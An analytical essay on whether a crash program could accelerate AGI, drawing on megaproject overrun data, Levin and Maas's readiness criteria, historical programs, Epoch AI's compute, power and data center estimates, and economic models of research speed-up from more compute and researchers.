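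Overruns differ greatly between types of project. Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles* lists Flyvbjerg's average cost overruns for energy projects.

| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% |
| Fossil fuel plants | 16% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Transmission lines | 8% |
| Solar power | 1% |

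The figures cover only completed projects, not plants that were abandoned or are still under construction. The Boston University Institute for Global Sustainability (2025) found a similar pattern in a separate dataset. More than 60 percent of energy projects went over budget, while solar and transmission projects often finished early or below their expected cost.

Flyvbjerg's explanation is modularity. Workers build a solar farm by repeating the same small installation thousands of times. They can correct a mistake in the first row before they reach the last, and a manager can add crews to work on different rows at once. A nuclear plant or a dam is usually a custom design, and its builders may discover a mistake only when the structure is nearly finished. Saïd Business School's *Research shows how to slash cost of megaprojects while boosting delivery speed* gives the example of the Madrid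 Metro, which used one modular design for every station and beat industry averages for cost and time. However, solar farms are easier to build than reactors, so modularity can't account for the whole gap in the table.

An overrun is the difference between a result and a forecast, so it depends as much on the forecast as on the work. None of these figures therefore measures the effect of extra resources. Suppose a government plans to finish a project in four years and takes six, but would have taken nine with an ordinary budget. The project is 50 percent over schedule, even though the extra money saved three years. The Manhattan Project far exceeded its early cost estimates but was remarkably fast. A project can also finish on time because its managers chose an easy date.

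The overruns are better evidence about how far to trust promised budgets and dates. If only 8 percent of projects keep to both their budget and their schedule, anyone who announces a date for a new kind of machine should expect to miss it, even with generous funding. Budzier says the strongest warning sign of a large cost overrun is a team that calls its project unique, because such a team stops learning from earlier projects. A first-of-a-kind reactor does have fewer precedents, but many of its parts resemble things people have built before.

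Repetition can help even inside a project like ITER. Genova 24's *Fusion For Energy, l'Europa consegna l'ultimo settore del Vacuum Vessel di Iter* (2026) reports that Europe worked on its five vacuum vessel sections for 16 years and delivered all of them in the last two years. The first therefore took about 14 years, and the others followed within two. The factories had been working on several sections at once, so experience with the first explains only part of the difference.

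## How can one tell in advance whether a crash program would succeed?

The US government set out to build an atomic bomb in 1942 and had one three and a half years later. In 1983 DARPA started a program to create machine intelligence, which it still had not achieved after ten years. Both programs had generous funding and able scientists. Before paying for another crash program, a government would want to know which of these two the new program resembles. In 2020 Levin and Maas proposed a way to judge this for AGI.

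### Surface area

Levin and Maas start from a problem's surface area, which is how far it can be divided into parts that people can work on at the same time. They give the example of a bomb program begun in 1932, which would have had too little surface area to produce a bomb within a few years on any budget.

They place progress toward AGI on a scale. At one end is the time before Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, when nobody had formulated the problem and money would have made almost no difference. At the other end, every scientific question has been answered, and engineers only have to build the hardware or feed in the data. Somewhere in between, the surface area becomes large enough for a crash program to build AGI within several years. They define a crash program, very roughly, as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects.

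AGI might not yet have reached the point where a crash program could succeed, because basic discoveries are still missing. Levin and Maas thought this most likely in 2020. AGI might already have reached that point, in which case a rich government could overtake the companies by spending more on computers and data. Or it might never reach it, because one last discovery could turn existing machines into AGI with almost no further resources.

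Nobody could confirm this last possibility in advance, since the only proof would be the sudden appearance of AGI. Levin and Maas consider it unlikely, based on precedents such as Apollo and the Human Genome Project. But they drew their examples from large engineering projects, which made that conclusion almost inevitable, whereas a list of mathematical proofs would have suggested the opposite.

### The criteria

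Levin and Maas suggest six signs that a problem, in their case artificial general intelligence (AGI), is ready for a crash program. Researchers should have a list of sub-problems whose solutions would together produce AGI. They should also know how much performance improves with more computing, data or training time. The remaining work should depend more on equipment than on new ideas, because twice as many researchers don't make twice as many discoveries. There should be several ways around each likely obstacle, and tests should give quick results. The last sign is the behavior of companies and governments, which may know things that outsiders don't.

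The speed of feedback can matter more than the size of the budget. Suppose a team has to run 100 tests, each depending on the result of the one before. The series takes a little over three months if each test takes a day, but 25 years if each test takes three months. Extra money helps only if it makes the tests shorter.

The criteria have no thresholds. Levin and Maas admit that the criteria are vague, and explain that if anyone could make them fully concrete, we would already know how close AGI was.

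### Testing the criteria on past projects

The Manhattan Project meets most of the criteria, though less clearly than it seems to in hindsight. Levin and Maas include explosive lenses, the shaped charges that squeeze the plutonium in an implosion bomb, among the sub-problems that scientists had to identify first. But Los Alamos did not reorganize around implosion until 1944, more than two years into the project. The project succeeded with an incomplete list of sub-problems, partly because it also had a uranium bomb to fall back on.

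A list of sub-problems is a weak test by itself, because failed programs had such lists too. DARPA named the chips, computer architectures and software that Strategic Computing would need, and the 1976 fusion plan attached dates and budgets to its list. The second criterion might have stopped DARPA, which badly underestimated how much computing it needed, but in 1983 nobody had the data to apply it.

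Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *Moonshot Science*, compared several successful programs with the War on Cancer, which President Nixon launched in 1971. They concluded that the successful programs began with a better understanding of the basic science. But they already knew how each program had turned out, which makes it easy to pick out the science that mattered. One of their successes is the development of AIDS drugs. Researchers discovered HIV in 1983, and the first drug against it, a compound that chemists had made in 1964 and tried against cancer, arrived in 1987. When doctors saw the first AIDS cases in 1981, they didn't know that a retrovirus was the cause, so they couldn't have counted the compound as a sign that the field was ready. Casadevall and Fang answered "Perhaps" to the question of whether cancer research was ready for a new crash program in 2016.

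Some scientists doubted in advance that the War on Cancer would succeed. Nixon had called for the kind of concentrated effort that split the atom and took astronauts to the Moon. *Scientific opposition to the war on cancer* (Cook, 2010) quotes the cancer researcher Sol Spiegelman, who compared the plan to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. Spiegelman's warning is more credible because he was arguing against more money for his own field. Other scientists had a more self-interested reason to object, because they feared that cancer research would take money from their own.

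Spiegelman was right that a cure wasn't close, but the money did help researchers understand cancer. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* says that within ten years Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop had found the first cancer-causing genes in human cells, and that doctors can now cure more than half of metastatic melanoma cases. The hospital isn't neutral, since one of its board members chaired the panel behind the 1971 law, and some of these advances would probably have come anyway. Still, funding can give researchers more ways to approach a problem even when it comes too early to solve it.

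A premature crash program can also do harm. *The cure of cancer* (1976) accepts that targeted research sometimes produces large benefits, but says it is seriously difficult to decide when the time is right for it. It warns that the better researchers may refuse to join a crash program and then lose their funding because their work lies outside the main effort.

Experts can be too pessimistic as well. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that many scientists at first dismissed the atomic bomb as a remote possibility, then changed their minds as experimental results came in. The majority's skepticism was wrong about the bomb in early 1939, though it was right about cancer in 1971.

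### Evidence from weapons programs

Weapons programs allow a better test because there are many of them and auditors record how mature the technology was when development began. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) assessed 62 weapon systems. Only 16 percent began development with fully mature technologies. Costs rose by 2.6 percent in programs that started with mature technologies and by 32.3 percent in those that didn't.

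Those figures cover only cost, but GAO has also found that programs which gather more knowledge early tend to keep closer to their schedules. Programs with mature technologies may simply be easier. The correlation can still help predict which programs will go well, but it doesn't show that a manager could improve a hard program by delaying its start.

The Pentagon has a fast track meant to produce a prototype or a usable weapon within two to five years. GAO found in several annual reviews that almost half the programs on this track had started with immature technologies. According to Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026), GAO judged seven of eight current projects immature, including a hypersonic cruise missile. Shelby Oakley, a GAO director, said this was why the military wasn't getting new weapons any faster.

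Engineers can judge in advance, at least roughly, whether a project is ready for a crash program when they know what the finished product will contain. For a missile, they can list the engine, sensors and heat shield and check whether each one works. There is no agreed list of components for AGI, so they can't yet use this method to judge whether AGI is ready for a crash program.

### Does heavy investment show that AGI is close?

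Levin and Maas therefore relied largely on the sixth criterion. In 2020 Amazon, Alphabet, Intel, Microsoft and Apple each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development, but no AI laboratory had secured multibillion-dollar annual funding. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI, spread over several years. They argued that these companies would have been paying far more if any laboratory could have made a convincing case that AGI was within reach.

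Epoch AI estimated that AI training hardware in the United States was worth about $99 billion by July 2025, and spending has kept rising since. Levin and Maas thought that only a few governments could afford a crash program, but Epoch AI found that US companies were on course to spend about as much on AI hardware as a program funded at Apollo's share of national income. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

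If low spending was evidence against readiness in 2020, high spending should be evidence for it now. The strength of that evidence depends on how often companies would spend this heavily on a field that wasn't ready. Suppose we start by giving AGI a 20 percent chance of being ready for a crash program, and companies would spend heavily in 90 percent of cases where it was ready. If they would also spend heavily in 10 percent of cases where it wasn't, seeing the spending raises the chance to 69 percent. If they would spend heavily in 60 percent of cases where it wasn't, the chance rises only to 27 percent.

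The 60 percent assumption seems closer to the truth, so the spending is weak evidence that AGI is ready. Companies can sell AI systems that fall far short of AGI, whereas an unfinished atomic bomb was of no use to the wartime government. *AGI is not a milestone*, an AI Snake Oil essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, points out that AI executives have publicly promised AGI within a few years and that some companies' valuations may depend on it. Rivalry also weakens the evidence, since Levin and Maas themselves expected governments to start crash programs out of fear that a rival would do so first, even while unsure that the science was ready.

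Investors and governments have also been wrong before. DARPA misjudged Strategic Computing, as Levin and Maas acknowledge, and the driverless car industry spent about $100 billion and missed its target dates by years.

Investors' behavior in 2020 and 2026 can have been a good guide both times only if researchers made the crucial discoveries in between. If AGI only needs larger versions of the systems of 2020, the field was ready then and investors missed it. If AGI still needs a discovery that nobody has made, today's spending wrongly suggests that the field is ready.

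Levin and Maas wrote that if leading scientists couldn't say how they would use a much larger budget, the surface area probably wasn't growing. AI laboratories plainly can use larger budgets. Their spending shows that they know how to build better models with more money, but not that those models will become AGI.

### Are the Manhattan Project and Apollo good comparisons?

Martin and Halina object that the Manhattan Project started from well-understood physics, while nobody understands the principles behind intelligence, in animals or in machines. They prefer to compare AI to the electrical grid, which grew piece by piece while people argued about what form it should take and who should control it. Levin and Maas agreed that AI research was less mature than nuclear physics had been, but replied that this could change.

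A technology can also work before anyone understands it. Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes* lists three rules from the policy researchers Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson for when research is likely to solve a social problem. The technology itself must produce most of the result, people must be able to agree on whether it succeeded, and researchers must already have a standard core to improve. Vaccines meet these rules, but methods of teaching reading don't, because their success depends on the classroom. The first vaccine came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom more than two centuries ago, according to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. By these rules, today's AI models could be a core worth improving even without a theory of intelligence.

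AGI does worse on the rule about agreeing on what counts as success. AI Snake Oil notes that an atomic explosion leaves no doubt about success, but when OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, some commentators called it AGI and others saw marginal progress. Without a clear goal, managers of a crash program can't work out which tasks are on the critical path, and teams may pursue higher test scores without making a system more useful.

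A program could avoid some of this by choosing a narrower goal that is easier to check, such as a system that can do AI research by itself, though choosing that goal doesn't bring it any closer. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* bases its reply to Kapoor and Narayanan on AI gaining that ability. It predicts that AI will start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and become so capable that their doubts about its abilities no longer apply. AI Snake Oil concedes that this could happen and supports an early-warning system for it, but expects the cost of computing and the need for real-world data to slow it down.

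Chessen and Martell object to the idea of a single blueprint. They expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology with thousands of uses rather than one weapon, and they want the government to fund alternatives to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This funding would satisfy the criterion about parallel approaches by making a crash program less dependent on one idea.

Feedback is also much faster for some parts of AGI than for others. A computer can check a program or a formal proof quickly, but driverless cars and travel-booking agents, which Cotra and Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, have to fail under real conditions before their developers can correct them. Developers have to wait for those failures, and customers may not want to be test subjects. If AGI has to handle nearly all cognitive tasks, a crash program could make rapid progress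 on the tasks with fast feedback and still be held up by the rest.

Epoch AI estimates that a national project could bring the growth of training compute forward by about two years, with roughly one of those years coming from pooling chips that separate organizations already have. The project would bring AGI forward by the same amount only if compute is the main thing still missing.

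## How quickly can money be turned into computing capacity?

Lead time, the time between deciding to invest in computing capacity and being able to use it, grows with the size of the order. A laboratory that wants a thousand chips for a month can rent them within days, but one that wants a hundred million may have to wait for somebody to build a chip factory.

### From rented chips to new factories

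In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated the lead time at each level of investment.

| What the laboratory needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
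| A major upgrade of a chip plant | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Cloud companies can rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips at short notice, enough for a training run of about 10^24 operations. A laboratory that needs tens of thousands usually buys them and waits for delivery. Hundreds of thousands of chips often require a new building, and a million may also require a new power plant.

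Chips are also in short supply. In 2024, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, produced one to two million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time. To expand a plant, TSMC has to order machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, wait 12 to 18 months for them to arrive, and then install and adjust them. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected the first shortages to be in memory and in the packaging that joins it to the chip, and thought they would hold growth in chip production to about 65 percent a year through 2027.

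As spending rises tenfold four times, from $30 million to $300 billion, the lead time rises from almost nothing to about four and a half years. Epoch AI rounds this to one extra year for each tenfold increase. That figure is rough, and later in the same essay Epoch AI puts the extra time at eight months and calls four months plausible.

### Do investors wait for returns?

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Assuming longer lead times, Epoch AI moved the date to about 2035.

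Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so adding a year for each would delay the date by less than two years. Epoch AI gets a five-year delay because it assumes that delays accumulate, with investors paying for one expansion, waiting until the new models are in use, and only then deciding whether to pay for the next.

Suppose a company wants a thousand times as much compute, which takes three tenfold expansions with lead times of two, three and four years. If its investors wait for each expansion before funding the next, the company needs nine years. If they pay for all three at the start, it needs only four, but they must commit the whole sum before they know whether the first expansion was worth its cost.

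The delay to 2035 therefore depends as much on investors as on builders, and by 2026 the largest companies were already making large purchase commitments. Tom's Hardware's *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* reports an analyst's rough estimate of these multi-year commitments by Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Alphabet's share rose from about $150 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $811 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

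Investors may not tolerate this level of spending for long. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had $36.4 billion left over after their investments. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, and big technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after reporting their results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Still, a case study of Anthropic listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

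The slowdown that Epoch AI predicted hadn't clearly arrived by mid-2026. Its records show that the largest site grew from the computing power of about 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 to that of 760,000 in May 2026, doubling every seven months. Projections for the sites then planned or under construction rise from the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028. At that rate, capacity would double every ten months, so growth may be starting to slow. But these figures cover single sites, and a company can also add capacity by opening more of them.

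### How xAI built Colossus in 122 days

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built a data center called Colossus in Memphis in 122 days. It opened with about 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. A project of that size usually takes one to two years.

xAI put the chips in an empty factory and ran temporary gas turbines until the local utility could supply more power. The 122 days therefore leave out the time it takes to put up a building. When Epoch AI estimates opening dates from satellite images, it allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. xAI beat that allowance by only four weeks. Most of the time it saved came from having a roof on the first day.

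The 122 days probably also leave out much of the wait for chips. Large orders usually take about half a year to arrive, so xAI must have placed its order before the work began or received unusually fast delivery.

Spending more can't create many more empty factories with good power connections. Cloud companies used to reuse the electrical equipment of old steel mills and car factories, but they now build from scratch and compete for skilled workers and parts, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. Developers can partly make up for the shortage of sites by building data centers as modules in a factory. Crusoe makes container-sized modules with the power, cooling and chips already installed, and Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell* reports that they can start work in as little as three months. Each module supplies about one megawatt, so a gigawatt site would need about a thousand.

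### Did later sites match it?

xAI's own second site, Colossus 2, came closest. Epoch AI's first record of it, from the end of February 2025, shows no capacity. By October 19 the site had 280,000 H100-equivalents, so the work took a little under eight months if it began around that first record.

Much of the larger figure comes from better chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) treats each of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at a site in Abilene, Texas, as equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. If Colossus 2 opened with similar chips, it had roughly 112,000 of them, only slightly more than the first Colossus had. On that assumption, xAI took nearly twice as long to install about the same number of chips, though together the new chips could do 2.8 times as much computing.

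Other companies have taken longer. In Epoch AI's database, the time from the start of construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Construction at Abilene, part of the $500 billion Stargate program by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, began in the second quarter of 2024, and the first chips were running by September 2025. By November 2026 the site could supply its computers with about 824 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Including cooling, that is roughly 1.15 of the planned 1.2 gigawatts, so building nearly the whole site took about two and a half years. It needs about four times as much power as Colossus did in 2025.

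The forecast in Epoch AI's 2025 essay may have been too pessimistic about the largest sites. It gave a completion date of late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana, but the November 2026 ranking lists projected completion in 2028.

### What could a US national project buy?

In its July 2025 estimate for a national project, Epoch AI assumed spending at Apollo's peak share of national income, about $244 billion a year, and a single training run on all the chips. It also assumed that 80 percent of the money, or $195 billion, would go on hardware, and that a dollar would buy 30 percent more computing each year. Three years of spending would then buy as much as $779 billion at the first year's prices:

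$195 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) ≈ $779 billion

Each of those dollars buys 22 billion operations per second, which makes 1.7 × 10^22 in total. In practice chips run at about 40 percent of their rated speed, but they work twice as fast with less precise, 8-bit numbers. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds,

1.7 × 10^22 × 0.4 × 2 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 operations

Epoch AI also projected Nvidia's sales to US companies, which gave about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, enough for about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. Its headline figure of 2 × 10^29 lies between the two results. A training run of that size would use about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's, and it is the basis for the two-year gain mentioned earlier.

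The estimate depends partly on the price of computing. If a dollar bought no more computing in the third year than in the first, the first result would fall by a quarter, to 0.9 × 10^29. Epoch AI mentions that so much extra demand could raise prices, but it did not include this in the calculation.

Epoch AI's estimate that the national project's 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts looks too low. The seven Stargate sites will need more than 9 gigawatts for about 20 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, the national project would need about 12 gigawatts, or about 15 with the figure Dean used for 2027. The new gas plants planned for 2027 would supply only 8.8 gigawatts, so the government would have to find more plants or take power from other users.

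Epoch AI also warned that testing takes time. Before a very large training run, a laboratory does smaller ones to check that its methods still work at a larger scale, and Epoch AI thinks this may be partly why GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. If a laboratory does three test runs, each ten times as large as the one before, and each takes 100 days of training and 60 days of analysis, testing takes 16 months in total. The laboratory could do the first two while the data centers were being built. But the third, at a tenth of the final size, would need about 2.7 million H100-equivalents to finish training in 100 days, and those chips would have to start running more than five months before the final run.

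### The money arrived without a national project

The largest technology companies soon spent more than Epoch AI had imagined the government spending. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Quartz (2026), and the plan for 2026 comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| Year | Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $224 billion |
| 2025 | $413 billion |
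| 2026 (planned, as of October) | $720–740 billion |

These totals include sites abroad and things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. A narrower comparison gives a similar answer. Investment in data centers, computing hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's overview of data centers, compared with 0.8 percent for the national project.

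The supply of chips also grew quickly. By Epoch AI's count, manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data, puts growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year. At that rate, the world would have the equivalent of about 66 million H100s by the end of 2026, more than twice the 27 million that Epoch AI expected a national project to gather by the end of 2027.

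But many companies share those chips and use many of them to serve customers. In November 2026 the three largest sites in Epoch AI's ranking had about 2.8 gigawatts in total for their computers: Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic (1,037 megawatts), Colossus 2 (946) and Abilene (824). Their order is uncertain, because one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. A training run on the scale Epoch AI described would therefore have to link several sites, which probably belong to competing companies.

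### Power and permits

Large power transformers take an average of 128 weeks to arrive, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026), while a data center takes about two years to build. If a developer orders a transformer on the first day of construction, the finished building will have no power for about 24 weeks. Extra builders would only lengthen that gap by finishing the building sooner, as with the late test rig in the earlier example.

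Developers can avoid the delay by ordering early. Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with their electricity. But the buyer may never need the equipment, which was also a risk with Warp Speed's vaccine factories.

They can also generate power on site. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will burn gas to avoid the queue for a grid connection, which Epoch AI expects to save time but raise costs. Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on its own turbines, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. But on-site plants still need much of the same scarce equipment, according to RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks*, so developers may still have to wait for it.

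The length of the grid queue is hard to judge. TechRadar's *European data center builders could be waiting six years to get connected* gives an average wait of 6.1 years for large sites, but the figure comes from a company that supplies power equipment. In the United States, developers have requested 1,066 gigawatts of connections, equivalent to more than 80 percent of the country's generating capacity. Many filed the same project with several utilities, and the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to only about 28 percent of the requested capacity, according to TechRadar's *'How do you know what's real?'*.

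Some delays have little to do with money. In New Mexico, state regulators blocked a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, one of the Stargate sites. Oracle then issued a force majeure notice, which protects a company financially when events outside its control delay or stop a project. Google halted work on two data centers in Finland for an environmental review after local protests. The Week's *Data centers* reports both cases and cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may open in the near term. Some of the rest may never have been realistic, since first-time developers are behind almost half of the US projects.

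### More capacity or higher prices?

Since 2022, the world's AI computing capacity has grown faster than the largest companies' spending, mainly because each new generation of chips does more work per dollar. We can't infer from this trend how much more capacity a larger budget buys in a given year, when every buyer chooses from the same chips. The changes three companies made to their 2026 plans are more informative.

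| Company | Earlier plan | Later plan | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | Memory became more expensive |
| Alphabet | $180–190 billion | $195–205 billion | Capacity arrived sooner |
| Microsoft | $175 billion | $170 billion | Outside suppliers delivered capacity late |

Amazon attributed its whole increase in 2026 capital spending to higher memory costs (Chen, 2026, *Amazon lifts 2026 capex to US$220 billion*). If so, it is paying 10 percent more for roughly the capacity it had already planned. Alphabet's increase was mainly for additional capacity, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU, SNDK, SKHY Stocks Jump*. Microsoft had money it couldn't spend in time.

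The research firm TrendForce estimates that memory will account for 47 percent of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, because of higher prices and larger orders (Evertiq, *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027*, 2026). Those shares look high compared with Bank of America's estimate that one gigawatt of AI data center costs $25–45 billion, with all the servers and chips accounting for about 60 percent. If memory took up 47 percent, little would be left for processors.

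UDN's *美銀上調三大CSP資本支出預測 示警資料中心建置成本升高* reports that Bank of America also found that the spot price of DRAM, the main type of memory, had risen 40 percent since the previous quarter. If a company paid 40 percent more for all its memory, the same equipment would cost 19 percent more if memory had been 47 percent of the bill, or 12 percent more if it had been 30 percent. Companies with long-term contracts would pay less.

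The larger budgets of 2026 bought much more capacity, but some of the money went to higher prices. For example, if memory makers produced only 10 percent more in a year while their customers spent 50 percent more, the price would rise by 36 percent. A single laboratory can get its chips sooner by outbidding the others, but then another buyer has to wait. The industry as a whole gets more chips only when new factories open. TechRadar expects new factories to ease the shortage in late 2027 or early 2028.

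## How much faster does AI research go with more compute and more researchers?

A laboratory with more chips can train a larger model, but it uses most of its research compute for other things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a public model. If AGI needs better methods as well as larger models, when it arrives depends partly on how much sooner researchers would find those methods with more chips and more colleagues.

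### The research production function

Economists describe research with a production function, an equation that relates the effort researchers put in to the progress they make. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use this one:

growth rate of A = α S^λ A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which in AI research usually means the efficiency of the algorithms. S is research effort, measured as an effective number of researchers, and α is a constant that sets the units. The parallelization exponent, λ, determines how much the pace rises when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If λ is below 1, the pace less than doubles because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the technology improves.

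With λ = 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.75). Ten times as many researchers make it 5.6 times as fast, and a hundred times as many make it 32 times as fast.

Growth slows again as ideas get harder to find, but a smaller team would run into the same difficulty later. If the number of researchers, S, stays constant, the time they need to reach a given level of technology is proportional to 1/S^λ, whatever the value of β. A goal that would take ten years therefore takes 5.9 years with twice as many researchers and 1.8 years with ten times as many.

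Keeping up a faster pace takes far more people. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would require research effort to rise 21.5-fold at once. It would then have to grow by 40 percent a year, instead of the usual 4 percent, because ideas would get harder to find ten times as quickly. By the end of the decade, research effort would be about 620 times its original level.

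### How reliable is the value of λ?

MacAskill and Moorhouse take their assumed λ of 0.75 from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who studied the whole economy from 1930 to 2015. Historical data alone can't easily separate the effects of duplicated work from those of ideas getting harder to find. Bloom's data give a β of 2.4 with λ = 0.75 and 3.1 with λ = 1.

Other economists have found some evidence that λ is above 0.5. Ekerdt and Wu argue that about half of the apparent duplication comes from a fall in researchers' average ability, because the most able people enter research first. Copies of an AI model are all equally able, so λ might be closer to 1 for them. If λ is between 0.5 and 1, ten times as many researchers would make progress 3.2 to 10 times as fast.

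Bloom's team measured effort by the money spent on research, which pays for equipment as well as people. The figure of 5.6 therefore applies to a laboratory with ten times as many researchers and ten times as many chips. We can't use it to predict what happens if a laboratory buys ten times as many chips for the same staff.

Estimates for AI itself are very different. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages estimates from three subfields and gets λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Taken literally, this λ means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe of researchers alone. Compute was growing quickly in the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers probably came from compute, a problem that Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The underlying data also use the number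 of people who published papers as a rough measure of the work done.

### What if researchers need more chips?

To find out what extra compute does for a fixed staff, we have to separate the two inputs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) does this with a standard formula from economics, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. With equal weights, it is

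pace = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is compute and L is research labor, both relative to today's amounts. The parameter ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, they are complements, and neither can fully make up for a shortage of the other.

If ρ is −0.2 and compute stays fixed at 1, L^ρ shrinks to zero as labor grows without limit, and the pace approaches ½^(−5). So even an unlimited supply of researchers could make progress at most 32 times as fast. The same limit applies to unlimited compute with a fixed staff, because the formula treats the two inputs alike.

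| ρ | Pace with 10 times as much of one input | With 100 times as much | With an unlimited amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |

The value of ρ matters a great deal if the supply of AI researchers is unlimited, but much less to a government considering buying ten times as many chips. Those chips would make research roughly two and a half to three times as fast for any ρ from −0.4 to 0. The gain is smaller if teams also duplicate each other's work, which λ measures. With ρ = −0.2 and λ = 0.75, ten times the compute makes research about 2.1 times as fast, and a hundred times makes it 3.8 times as fast.

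Giving compute and labor equal weights is another assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute therefore has a weight of two-thirds, ten times the compute makes research 4.1 times as fast instead of 2.8. But the most that unlimited labor can speed up research falls from 32 times to 7.6 times, so a modest change in the weights can matter as much as a change in ρ.

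### Is there really a limit?

Epoch AI pointed to a study of US manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4, which would limit AI research to about six times its present pace if compute stayed fixed. Forethought, a research organization, replied that economists' estimates for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15.

Forethought thinks these estimates overstate the limit for AI. In the data behind them, the ratio of labor to capital typically varies only about twofold, and nobody has tested the formula on changes of a thousandfold or more. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganize to use whatever is plentiful. Forethought expects fast AI researchers to reorganize in days or weeks, while a factory may need decades.

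The estimates also account for the number of workers but not their ability. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that ability is an important omission.

Forethought argues that researchers need compute only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A skeptic can answer that the useful experiments are those nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and those runs grow as algorithms improve. Forethought replies that the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet progress hasn't slowed.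 But the number of researchers also grew quickly over that decade, which may have made up for the shortage.

The formula also gives strange results at the extremes. Suppose a company has all of OpenAI's chips but only one programmer. With ρ = −0.2, the formula implies that hiring could never make the company more than 32 times as fast, although OpenAI's staff must be far more than 32 times as fast as one programmer. A defender of the formula can reply that equal weights don't apply to such an unbalanced company, because one programmer can't use the chips already there. But then the limit depends on how well balanced today's laboratories are, and nobody has good measurements of that.

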